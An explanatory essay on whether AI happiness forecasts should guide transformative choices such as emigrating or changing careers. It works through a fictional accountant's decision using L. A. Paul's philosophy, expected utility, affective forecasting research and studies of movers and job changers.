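# Should AI happiness predictions guide life-changing decisions such as moving or changing careers?

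## What is a transformative choice, and what would a happiness forecast add?

A happiness forecast is an AI system's prediction of a person's later wellbeing if she takes a particular option, ideally with a range to show how uncertain the prediction is. People facing large decisions have long sought similar predictions from friends, relatives and published statistics. Many now ask a chatbot. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal advice was already a primary use of language models in 2025. Some of the decisions where a forecast would be most welcome, such as moving to another country or starting a new career, also change the person who makes them. Philosophers call these transformative choices. The term comes from the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul, whose 2014 book *Transformative Experience* includes choosing a career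 as an example.

Ana, a fictional 34-year-old accountant in Leeds, can stay where she is or move to Lisbon and retrain as a teacher. She has never lived abroad or taught a class. She has the savings and paperwork for either option, so she only has to decide.

A transformative choice is one whose outcome teaches the chooser something she could learn only by living it, and may also change her core values. An experience can do either without the other. It is epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it. Paul (2015) explains this in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, still learns something the first time she sees red. Similarly, no description of Vegemite, the Australian yeast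 spread, will convey its taste to someone who has eaten nothing like it.

Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person what it is like, but it rarely changes her core preferences or values. An experience that does change them is personally transformative. Having a first child, Paul's main example, usually both teaches a person what the experience is like and changes her preferences or values. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds that emigrating to a new country and becoming a lawyer can do both too.

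Many moves and job changes are not transformative. Ana could transfer to her firm's Lisbon office for six months, keep her flat in Leeds, and come home with the same priorities. She could also switch from audit to tax without those priorities changing. Paul excludes new experiences that matter little or are easy to undo, because a person can simply try them and see. Being able to fly home does not make the larger move easy to undo in this sense, because three years of teaching may change what Ana wants from work, and resigning would not reverse that change.

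Whether the choice is transformative also depends on Ana's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes an exchange in which Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replied that someone with experience that close may already have gone through the transformation. The same step can therefore be transformative for one person and not for another. If Ana had grown up in Porto, or had taught English in Madrid for two years after university, she would find much less in Lisbon that was new to her. Moving between two western European cities may also not be enough by itself, and the retraining probably makes the stronger case. Some people become parents without any deep change in what they care about, and Paul holds that nobody can know in advance whether they will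 be one of them. Ana can likewise say only that her choice may well be transformative.

### The calculation and its missing entries

The prevailing standard of rational choice, though it has rivals, is expected utility theory. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sets it out as a procedure that a person can follow. Ana lists her options. For each option she lists the outcomes it could lead to, then judges how probable each outcome is and how much value it would have for her. She multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected value, and she picks the option with the highest one. In symbols, for an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

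$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times V(o)$$

With illustrative numbers, and values on a scale from 0 to 10, Ana's working might look like this.

| Option | Outcome in five years | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Settled, likes teaching | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Lisbon | Settled, dislikes teaching | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Lisbon | Back in Leeds, looking for work | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
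| Leeds | Promoted and content | 0.6 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Leeds | Same desk, restless | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |

Lisbon scores 6.8 and Leeds 6.2, so Ana should go. But the result depends on the 9 in the top row. If she lowers only that entry to 7, Lisbon falls to 5.8 and she should stay. The two cities tie when that entry is 7.8.

Ana can fill in much of the table. She can name the options and the main outcomes, and look up how many trainee teachers drop out and how many emigrants return. Those rates are for other people, but they give her a starting point. She can also fill in parts of the value column, such as a teacher's salary, the pension she would give up, and the cost of flights home.

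Ana does not know what Paul calls the subjective value of the outcome, which is the value to a person of living through it, including what it is like. As Villiger (2024) explains Paul's account in *Transformative Experience*, a person finds this value by imagining herself in the outcome, and she can do that only if she has had an experience of that kind before. Ana has no such experience to draw on. A rough estimate would be enough, since the standard allows for approximation and even some mistaken beliefs, but Paul argues that someone in her position cannot make even a rough one. Paul concludes that the calculation cannot be done for choices like hers.

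The Leeds rows are easier for her to judge, because they describe a life close to the one she already has. She still can't judge them fully, since if she stays she never finds out what she missed.

The 9 could also reflect either Ana's current values or the values she would have later. If teaching leads her to care less about money and more about her pupils, then at 39 she might give a 9 to a life she would score at 6 today. Register and colleagues therefore list three things that a well-informed chooser needs to know: how each outcome fits her current values, how likely the outcomes are (including changes in her values), and how she would judge each outcome as the person she would have become. A table with a single value column does not distinguish the first from the third.

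### What a forecast could supply

An AI system can help with such a table by finding information that already exists or by generating information that does not, a distinction Villiger draws. A chatbot that looks up the drop-out rate for trainee teachers is finding information, and this help is modest because Ana could have done it herself, more slowly. A happiness forecast generates information by estimating how happy Ana in particular would be in a life she has not led.

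Register and colleagues point out that her other sources each fall short of that. Statistics give the average for a group, and Ana may not resemble its average member. A friend who moved to Lisbon can only describe their own experience. Ana's imagination is specific to her, but her mood at the time will colour what she imagines.

Register and colleagues propose a "digital life model", which would combine an AI simulation of one person's mind with a model of her circumstances and run the two forward many times under each option. Ana would get back a handful of typical life paths with rough likelihoods, each described as if by the Ana who had ended up there. The proposal is hypothetical. Register and colleagues offer no technical blueprint and leave open whether anyone could build such a system. It serves here as an example of a very ambitious forecast, which would go beyond a score for each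 city and also describe how Ana's values would change.

### Which happiness?

A forecast has to predict something measurable, and "happiness" covers at least three things. The OECD (2025), the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets guidelines for national statistics offices, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life. Surveys usually measure it as life satisfaction, a rating of life as a whole, typically on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. Affect means feelings at a particular time, and experienced affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Eudaimonia is, roughly, the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful. In Britain, Ana might answer questions about all three in one questionnaire from the ONS, the national statistics office, which asks people how satisfied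 they are with their lives, whether the things they do feel worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday.

Ana's answers may not all change in the same direction, so whether Lisbon would make her happier could depend on which question she has in mind. In her first year of teaching she might sleep badly, dread Mondays and rate her life at 6, but feel for the first time that her work is worth doing. Research on parents also gives a mixed picture. According to Paul's summary, parents seem to have higher highs and lower lows than other people, while many measures show lower average life satisfaction among those with children at home, although the findings conflict.

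Happiness forecasts usually predict life satisfaction. One likely reason is that developers have far more data for training and checking forecasts of life satisfaction than of meaning. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys. The OECD finds that countries have converged on a standard measure of it but still differ in how they measure affect and eudaimonia, which includes a sense of meaning.

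The large tests of language models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) did the same with six newer models and 93,901 people. In both studies, the profiles described people's current lives, and the models estimated the life satisfaction each person had reported in the same survey. Neither study followed anyone through a decision. To get a forecast for Ana from such a model, someone would have to write the profile of a 39-year-old teacher in Lisbon and hope it matched the person Ana would become.

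Some forecasts also predict how people will feel, but over much shorter spans. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition whose tasks included predicting, partly from people's own writing, how pleasant and how energised they would feel next. For 92 per cent of those people, the data covered a single two-week stretch.

The entry missing from Ana's table is subjective value, which in Paul's sense is what living the life would be worth to her. None of these measures quite captures that. A predicted 8 out of 10 is an answer she would give to a survey, and Paul allows that a fuller, happier life may or may not amount to higher life satisfaction. Anyone who copies a forecast into the value column is assuming that the rating is a fair substitute for subjective value.

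### Four ways to use the number

Suppose Ana gets a forecast of her life satisfaction three years from now. Her predicted score is 7.4 in Lisbon, with a likely range of 5.6 to 8.8, and 6.9 in Leeds, with a likely range of 6.2 to 7.6. She could respond in at least four ways, and arguments about AI and life decisions depend heavily on which one people have in mind.

She can treat the forecast as information. The Lisbon range is wide, so she asks what the low end looks like and finds that in most of those outcomes she never learned Portuguese properly. She books lessons and visits a school. She may not use the 7.4 itself any further. Villiger describes a related benefit of talking to an AI system, in which the conversation prompts a person to think and the resulting insight is their own.

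Ana can give the forecast some weight. In her table, she lowers the good Lisbon outcome from 9 to 8 because the system predicts she will be less happy there than she expects. She still considers her friends in Leeds, her pension and her wish to do something useful, and together these may outweigh the forecast. This is how people are ordinarily supposed to treat advice. Paul describes a chooser who takes in what experts and friends offer and then weighs it from her own perspective.

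By contrast, Ana defers to the forecast if she chooses an option because the forecast favours it, without weighing the reasons herself. Paul gives an example that predates chatbots. Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one purely because the wellbeing statistics favour childless people. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre. Register and colleagues fear that users might similarly treat detailed AI predictions as mandates.

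Finally, Ana can let the system decide. She instructs an AI agent to compare the two cities and act on the result, and it accepts the training place and emails her notice to the firm. When she defers, she still sees the number and could refuse, but here she has given up the chance to do either in advance.

The line between giving a forecast weight and deferring to it is blurry in practice, but a new reason can help show which someone is doing. Suppose a charity in Leeds offers Ana a job the week after she reads the forecast. If she has been giving the forecast weight, she has to reconsider her decision, but if she has been deferring to it, she can only run it again. The form of the output also affects how much is left for her to weigh. Some systems predict a person's preference directly rather than the outcomes, as Netflix does when it ranks films for a viewer. An output of just "Lisbon"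 would leave Ana little to weigh, while her actual forecast leaves her a lot because its two ranges overlap so much.

How far Ana should go along this scale depends on whether the forecast is more accurate than her own and whether following it would leave the choice hers. We can test the first, at least in principle, by comparing predictions with what people later report. But even an excellent forecast doesn't settle the second. Ana might follow one to Lisbon and be unable to give her new colleagues any reason for coming except that it predicted she would be happier there.

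## How well do people predict their own happiness after a big change?

Ana made her own happiness forecast when she gave the good Lisbon outcome a 9. An AI system can improve on that only if its number is closer to the rating she would later give. Psychologists call a prediction of how one will feel after a future event an affective forecast. Since the 1990s, they have compared many such forecasts with what people report afterward.

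In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review experiments that they and other psychologists ran. They find that people can generally tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The most common error, called the impact bias, is to overestimate the feeling's strength or duration. Researchers have found it in people predicting how they would feel after a breakup, an unwanted pregnancy test result and a lost promotion. Ana can probably trust her sense that she would rather finish her teacher training than fail it, but her prediction of a 9 for her life in five years' time deserves less trust because it is a guess about strength and duration.

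People mispredict their happiness partly because they often imagine one version of an event and then live through another, as Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) point out in *Immune Neglect*. "Teaching in Lisbon" could mean a calm primary school near the river or a crowded secondary school an hour away by bus. But Ana could still mispredict her happiness even if she knew exactly which school she would get.

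### Thinking too much about what would change

When Ana imagines Lisbon, she pictures the light, the river and a classroom, but not the dentist, her tax return or a cold in February, which will take up much of her attention in either city. Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much we will think about an event and underestimate how much everything else will affect our feelings.

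In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 undergraduates at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others estimated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. After adjustment for demographic differences, the students' ratings of their own lives differed between the regions by 0.01 points, but Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour and Californians predicted 0.64.

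The Californians liked their climate more, by 2.35 points, but this barely showed in how they rated their lives as a whole. Climate also seemed more important to students when they rated someone in the other region rather than their own. Schkade and Kahneman conclude, "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." They add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. The students ranked job prospects among the most important parts of life and climate among the less important. Ana is therefore more likely to misjudge how happy she would be in Lisbon if she focuses on the weather than if she focuses on the teaching.

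In the California study, students guessed how someone similar to themselves would rate life in each region, and Schkade and Kahneman compared those guesses with the ratings of people who already lived there. The results show that the students had mistaken beliefs about the two regions. Because nobody in the study moved, it doesn't show what would happen to a particular student who left Ohio for Los Angeles.

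A study of student housing comes closer to answering this question, because the students who made the predictions then lived in the dormitories. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked college students to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be overall a year after a lottery assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. Wilson and Gilbert report that the students expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. This is strong evidence because the lottery prevented happier students from choosing the nicer dormitories.

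The students focused on the wrong things. According to Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (2010), first-year students there named social life, community and roommates as the main influences on their happiness. But just before they learned their housing assignments, they put much more emphasis on the buildings. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, explains that the buildings stood out in any comparison because they differed a lot, while social life varied less between them.

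Where Ana lives could still matter to her happiness. Students who drew a bad dormitory could keep their classes and many of their friends, but Ana would leave most of her friends behind, so her social life would differ greatly between the two cities. The study gives her a reason to spend less time comparing flats and more time working out who she would have dinner with.

Focalism also has a partial remedy. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 88 football fans at two rival universities to predict their happiness in the days after a match between their teams. About half first filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the match, estimating hour by hour what they would be doing. These fans expected to think about the match less than the others did, and they predicted smaller effects on their happiness over the following three days. Across three such studies, fans who had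 done the exercise were less likely to overestimate how long a result would affect them. Ana could spend ten minutes doing the same for an ordinary Tuesday in her third year in Lisbon. A fair test of an AI forecast would compare it with both her first guess and her prediction after this exercise.

### Failing to foresee one's own coping

People are good at making the best of bad outcomes. They find explanations and excuses, and they revise their opinion of whatever they lost. Gilbert and Wilson call these defences a psychological immune system. Because people are largely unaware of these defences, they tend to leave them out of their predictions, an error known as immune neglect.

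Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which participants failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those rejected by a single capricious interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a team, presumably because one person's verdict is easier to dismiss. People had not expected this difference.

The study closest to a career decision concerns tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after several years. Gilbert and colleagues sent questionnaires to current assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to former assistant professors whose tenure the university had decided on in the previous ten years. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be in general after getting tenure and after being refused it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 67 former assistant professors reported how happy they were.

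| Decision and time since | Average predicted happiness | Average reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure denied, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure denied, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors predicted a gap of about 2.5 points between success and failure for the first five years, but the reported gap was about 0.5. Their predictions for years six to ten were close to the reports. They seem to have known that they would recover from a refusal but expected recovery to take much longer than it did.

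Only seven people in the sample had been refused tenure in the previous five years, and Gilbert and colleagues warn against reading too much into the lack of a significant gap between the groups. The predictions and the reports of actual happiness also came from different people. Perhaps the professors who most dreaded refusal worked hardest to avoid it, and those who were refused had cared less to begin with.

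Gilbert and colleagues therefore followed a single group through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They questioned 57 voters outside a polling station and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 on average and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but after the election it averaged 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, had also risen from 2.93 to 3.60 on a 7-point scale, although he had not yet taken office. They had not expected to warm to him, which is the kind of unforeseen coping that the theory describes. The sample is tiny, though, and for most people an election matters less than a career.

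In these studies, people predicted their happiness much more accurately after good events than after bad ones. Students without a partner predicted a happiness rating of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in new relationships reported 5.91. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted 3.89 two months after one, but those who had recently been through one reported 5.42. Later experiments by the same researchers found that people also overestimate the effect of good events, though less than for bad ones. Ana's fear of ending up back in Leeds without a job may therefore be more exaggerated than her hope of enjoying the classroom.

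Coping also depends on whether people can go back. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with purchases they cannot return, because they work harder to justify what they cannot undo, and that they don't foresee this. Similarly, the Happier Lives Institute reports that patients with a permanent colostomy or ileostomy, operations that reroute the bowel, were more satisfied with their lives than patients who could later have theirs reversed. Ana might likewise settle better in Lisbon if she gave up her flat in Leeds, but findings about purchases and surgery are weak evidence about moving, and being able to return would still protect her if the move went badly.

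### Projecting the present and neglecting adaptation

People exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which is called projection bias. For example, a person who has just eaten underestimates how much she will want ice cream later in the week. Unlike the impact bias, projection bias can make people underestimate a future feeling. Ana may assume that she will always want to escape her desk if she fills in her table after a miserable week of audits, but she may be unable to imagine minding the work if she fills it in during a good week. Projection bias is a particular problem in a transformative choice because the choice may change the tastes she projects forward.

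People also fail to allow for adaptation, the fading of their response to new circumstances over time. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that someone who wonders what it is like to be paraplegic will imagine becoming paraplegic, and the first weeks differ greatly from the fifth year. Similarly, when Ana imagines living in Lisbon, she is probably imagining her arrival. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale within a year. They later reported a rise of 15 points. People don't adapt to everything, however. The Midwestern students were still less satisfied with their winters than the Californians were with theirs.

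Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, combine these errors in a simple model. The two economists treat a prediction as a blend of how the person will actually feel and how she feels now:

$$\text{predicted} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{later} + \alpha \times \text{present}$$

An α of 0 means the prediction is correct, and an α of 1 means the person expects to feel in the future exactly as she does today. Suppose a man rates his life at 4 just after losing his job and will rate it at 7 in five years. With an α of 0.5, he predicts 5.5, so he expects half of his actual recovery. In this model, he may be wrong because he underestimates how well he will adapt or does not foresee a change in his circumstances, such as a new job.

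Odermatt and Stutzer tested this with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people every year. It asked participants how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. The data cover 1991 to 2004 and include more than 180,000 yearly interviews. For each of six life events, Odermatt and Stutzer compared the prediction people made in their first interview after the event with their actual rating five years later. They used changes within each person so that a lifelong pessimist would not distort the result.

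Widowed people made the largest error, underestimating their later life satisfaction by 0.634 points on an 11-point scale. People who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. Odermatt and Stutzer found no consistent error in either direction for separation and divorce, where the results depended on which people they included.

Unforeseen adaptation explains at least part of these errors. People who were still widowed or disabled five years later had made errors of similar size, so new partners and medical recoveries cannot fully explain them. For unemployment, Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people whose workplace had closed, and found evidence against the possibility that pessimists were simply more likely to lose their jobs. The ratings themselves may still be unreliable, because people may use the scale differently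 after a loss, and a recently widowed woman may not feel comfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier soon.

Ana's task should be harder because she has to predict her happiness before she moves, whereas these people had already begun to live with the change when they made their predictions. The German results also suggest that several months in Lisbon would not necessarily make her a good judge of how happy she would be in her fifth year there.

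None of the six events was a move or a voluntary change of career, but two related findings come closer. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, used the same method on home buyers. Moving into a purchased home was associated with higher life satisfaction, but people overestimated the long-term gain. According to the abstract of the published version, reproduced by Neuroscience News, this was true of buyers for whom the purchase was a main reason for moving. Odermatt and Stutzer also cite research by Frijters and colleagues, which found that after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germans were too optimistic about their future satisfaction, especially those who moved west. Either the prospect of moving raised their hopes too far or optimists were more likely to move, and in both cases people about to move have reason to doubt their own high predictions.

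### How much of the bias comes from the questions?

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. As Odermatt and Stutzer explain the objection, a question about life after a particular event draws attention to that event. People asked how happy they would be in general after losing an election may instead say how they would feel about the loss. If researchers later ask them only how happy they are, the two answers differ partly because people were answering different questions.

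Asking people about one part of their lives can change what they consider when they judge their happiness. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 1998. They argued that people who fail to realise how rarely they will think about an event are making a real mistake, known as focalism. They also ran three laboratory studies in which they asked people how they felt only minutes after a bad event, when it was still on their minds. In the conditions that made coping easy, people still felt better than others had predicted. Wilson and Gilbert replied to Levine's group in 2013 with a paper titled *The Impact Bias Is Alive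 and Well*.

The German panel avoids much of the problem because both its questions ask about life satisfaction in general, without mentioning an event. The errors after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage still appeared. But a newly widowed person needs no reminder of her loss, so it could still have dominated her answer.

How much the dispute matters to Ana depends on how she uses her prediction. If Levine's group is right, some participants in these experiments were better forecasters than they seemed. But Ana could also answer a different question from the one she meant to ask. She might ask how happy she would be in Lisbon, answer how happy she would be about Lisbon, and enter the result in a column meant to describe her whole life. Her 9 would then be too high for that column, even if it accurately answered the question she had considered.

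*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three things that people might predict: how intense an emotion will be, how often they will feel it, and their general mood. The researchers studied 643 students who received exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or mood, and their overestimates of the effect on their mood grew as time passed. In further experiments, errors about frequency arose because people misjudged how often they would think about the event.

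Ana may therefore be fairly good at predicting how proud she will feel when a pupil finally understands fractions. She will probably be worse at predicting how often she will feel that way, or what her mood will be on days when nothing like that happens. These results are only indirect evidence about her life satisfaction in five years, which is a different measure.

### Are transformative experiences harder to predict?

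Paul's argument suggests that people should predict their happiness especially poorly when they have never had that kind of experience before. To test this, Mathony and Messerli, in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, sorted 84 affective forecasting studies into those about transformative experiences and those about other experiences, then compared the average size of the errors.

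People overpredicted the effect of transformative experiences about as much as that of other experiences, by 0.705 and 0.696 standard deviations respectively. Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether two results are close enough to count as the same in practice. The difference fell within the limit they had set of 0.24 standard deviations in either direction. They conclude that people are equally inaccurate in both cases. They suggest that the same biases may affect both kinds of prediction, and that people remember past experiences too poorly for those memories to help much.

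This is useful evidence against the idea that Ana's happiness in Lisbon must be harder to predict than her happiness after an ordinary event. It does not show that she can predict it well, since an average error of 0.7 standard deviations is substantial. The average errors could also match even if the errors vary much more for transformative events. People might all misjudge their happiness after ordinary events by about the same amount, but sometimes guess far too high and sometimes far too low for transformative ones. Any one prediction about a transformative event would then be much less reliable.

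The comparison also depends on how Mathony and Messerli sorted the studies, and a study's topic cannot show which participants' values changed through the experience. They also assume that people who have difficulty imagining an experience would make errors in predicting how happy it would make them. Paul could reject that assumption, since Ana might correctly guess that she would rate her life at 7 in Lisbon, perhaps because most people give ratings near 7, and still have no idea what teaching there would be like. The result is therefore better evidence about predictions of happiness than about subjective value, the entry that Paul thinks is missing from Ana's table.

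### When a wrong prediction leads to a wrong choice

Most of this research measures bias, the average gap between the happiness people predict and the happiness they later report. But Ana has to choose between two lives, so it matters most that she correctly predicts which one would make her happier.

Suppose she would actually rate her life at 6.0 in Lisbon and 6.5 in Leeds. The table shows what happens if she overrates both cities by two points, and if she overrates only Lisbon, which she pictures more vividly.

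| | Lisbon | Leeds | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating she would later give | 6.0 | 6.5 | Leeds |
| Prediction if she overrates both | 8.0 | 8.5 | Leeds |
| Prediction if she overrates only Lisbon | 8.0 | 6.5 | Lisbon |

Overrating both cities makes her less accurate overall, yet she still picks the one where she would be happier. Overrating only Lisbon sends her to the wrong one. In general, the gap that she predicts is the real gap plus the difference between her two errors:

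$$\text{predicted gap} = \text{real gap} + (\text{error for Lisbon} - \text{error for Leeds})$$

Equal errors cancel out. Unequal ones reverse her choice if they favour the worse city by more than the real gap.

The assistant professors got the order right on average, since those who received tenure reported somewhat higher happiness than those who did not. But they were wrong about the size of the gap, which can also matter. Someone who expects tenure to raise her happiness by 2.5 points may give up more evenings and weekends for it than she would for half a point. The students in the California and housing studies expected a clear difference where the reported averages were nearly equal. In such cases, the choice of place has little effect on happiness, but someone who moves expecting to be happier still has to pay for the move.

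Ana's errors are unlikely to cancel out. She knows Leeds well but has to imagine Lisbon, and focalism makes the differences between them seem larger. But she can't tell from the research which way to correct her table. If her 9 for the good Lisbon outcome should be 7.5, Lisbon's total falls from 6.8 to 6.05, below the 6.2 for Leeds, and she should stay. If she has also been too gloomy about coming home without a job, and that 4 should be 5.5, Lisbon's total rises to 6.35 and she should go. Both corrections follow from the impact bias. General advice to expect big events to affect her less could therefore make her predictions more accurate without helping her choose.

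The same applies to an AI system. If Ana overestimates how happy she would be in both cities by two points, a system that subtracts two from each score corrects her predictions but doesn't change her decision. To help her choose, it would have to estimate the difference in happiness between the two cities better than she does. That difference can't be observed directly, because she will live only one of the two lives.

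## What happens to wellbeing when people move or change careers?

Researchers can estimate how much a move or a new job changes wellbeing on average, even though they can't observe Ana both making the change and not making it. A forecast for Ana should start from that average. But reliable estimates are scarce because people who choose to move or change jobs differ from those who don't.

### Why comparing movers with stayers misleads

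Suppose a survey finds that Britons who moved to Lisbon rate their lives at 6.8 on average, while Britons who stayed at home average 7.0. Moving seems to have cost 0.2 points. But perhaps the movers were unhappier to begin with and would have averaged only 6.3 had they stayed. In that case, moving raised their ratings by 0.5. In general:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{average effect on movers} + (\text{movers' rating had they stayed} - \text{stayers' rating})$$

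Comparisons between movers and people who stayed have a selection problem, because the two groups may have differed before the move. No survey records how the movers would have felt had they stayed. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and income, but not for ones they haven't, such as a failing marriage.

Much of the research on migrants cannot show how moving changed their wellbeing, because it compares them with people who did not migrate. *Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) reviews studies that compare immigrants with people born in the destination country. Other researchers compared migrants in Chinese cities with people still living in the countryside. The migrants were less happy although their incomes were 2.4 times higher, and the researchers inferred that their aspirations had risen faster than their pay. But unhappy villagers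 may have been more likely to leave in the first place.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them, but people often resign or move at a low point. Suppose Ana lives in Leeds and usually rates her life at 7. Her rating falls to 5.5 during a miserable winter of audits, she moves to Lisbon, and a year later she is back at 7. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the 1.5-point rise to the move, though she might have recovered just as much in Leeds. An AI system trained on such records would make the same mistake.

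The best studies therefore look for cases where something other than people's own wishes affected who made the change.

### A coin toss for people who could not decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that the University of Chicago economist Steven Levitt launched in 2013 for people struggling with a decision. They chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt recruited mainly through his Freakonomics podcast and blog, along with Reddit and the press. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,203 about going back to school and 762 about moving. He surveyed people two and six months after the toss. About 30 per cent had named a friend or relative who could report on them.

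Nobody had to obey the coin, and on important decisions most people did what they would have done anyway. But those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Because chance decided who got heads, the two groups were alike on average before the toss. If the coin affected happiness only by prompting some people to change, the effect of changing is:

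$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{happiness after heads} - \text{happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads} - \text{share who changed after tails}}$$

For important decisions, Levitt's figures imply that after six months, people whose coin landed heads were about 0.24 points happier on a 10-point scale than those whose coin landed tails. Dividing by 0.112, the difference between the groups in the share who made a change, gives an estimated effect of changing of about 2.15 points. At two months the estimate was only 0.55 points, with a 95 per cent range from −0.4 to 1.5, so the effect could have been zero.

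The table compares the simple gap between changers and non-changers at six months with the estimate based on the coin toss. The ranges are calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

| Decision | Simple gap | Effect estimated from the coin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit my job | 1.89 | 5.20 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Go back to school | 0.95 | 0.01 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
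| Move | 0.82 | 3.18 | −2.3 to 8.6 |

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If they were judging well, those who were truly undecided should have ended up about equally happy either way. The combined result supports him, but the results for single decisions are very imprecise. A gain of 5.2 points from quitting is hard to take literally, since someone who starts at 6 out of 10 can gain only 4. The coin changed few people's decisions about quitting, and the estimate divides by that small number, which magnifies any noise in the happiness ratings. The coin had almost no effect on whether people had moved after two months, so the study is nearly useless for estimating how moving affected happiness by then. Ana plans to quit, retrain and move, but only the estimate for quitting has a range that excludes zero.

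The estimate also applies only to people whose decision the coin could sway. If Ana is torn, that makes it more relevant to her than an average over all movers, which includes many who were never in doubt. But she may differ from Levitt's volunteers, who tended to be young, male and highly educated, and were willing to consult a coin about major decisions, including ones about their marriages.

Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. Happy people who had made a change seemed especially likely to reply. He calculates that this could inflate the simple happiness gap between people who made a change and those who didn't by about 20 per cent at six months. It would distort the estimate based on the coin toss only if it happened more after heads than after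 tails, and he found no clear sign of that for important decisions.

People may also exaggerate how well their decisions turned out. Ratings from friends and relatives provide a partial check. Among pairs where both people replied at six months, the simple gap was 1.34 points in people's own ratings and 1.41 in those of their friends and relatives. There were too few pairs to check the coin estimate this way. The coin may also have affected happiness directly, for instance if someone who got tails resented the result for months.

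A forecaster couldn't reliably use the study to say who gains most. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Levitt (2016) divided the important decisions by income. The estimated gain at six months was 3.1 points for people earning over $50,000 and 0.6 for those earning less, but the true difference could be zero. The estimates for people under and over 30 were nearly the same. With 2,874 replies, Levitt could barely separate richer people from poorer ones, so the data can't support an estimate for a group as narrow as 34-year-old accountants.

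### The first year in a new job

Six months may be too soon to judge a new career. In *The relationship between employee job change and job satisfaction*, Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) tracked a sample of managers and found that job satisfaction was low before a voluntary job change, rose immediately afterwards and then declined, which they call the honeymoon-hangover effect. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of New Labor Market Entrants’ Job Satisfaction Trajectories*, describe the later decline as a return to people's baseline once they have settled in.

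Recruiters may contribute to the early high by overselling a job, and new arrivals tend to compare it with whatever made them leave their last one. Ana would compare her classroom with audit season in her first term, but with other classrooms by her third year.

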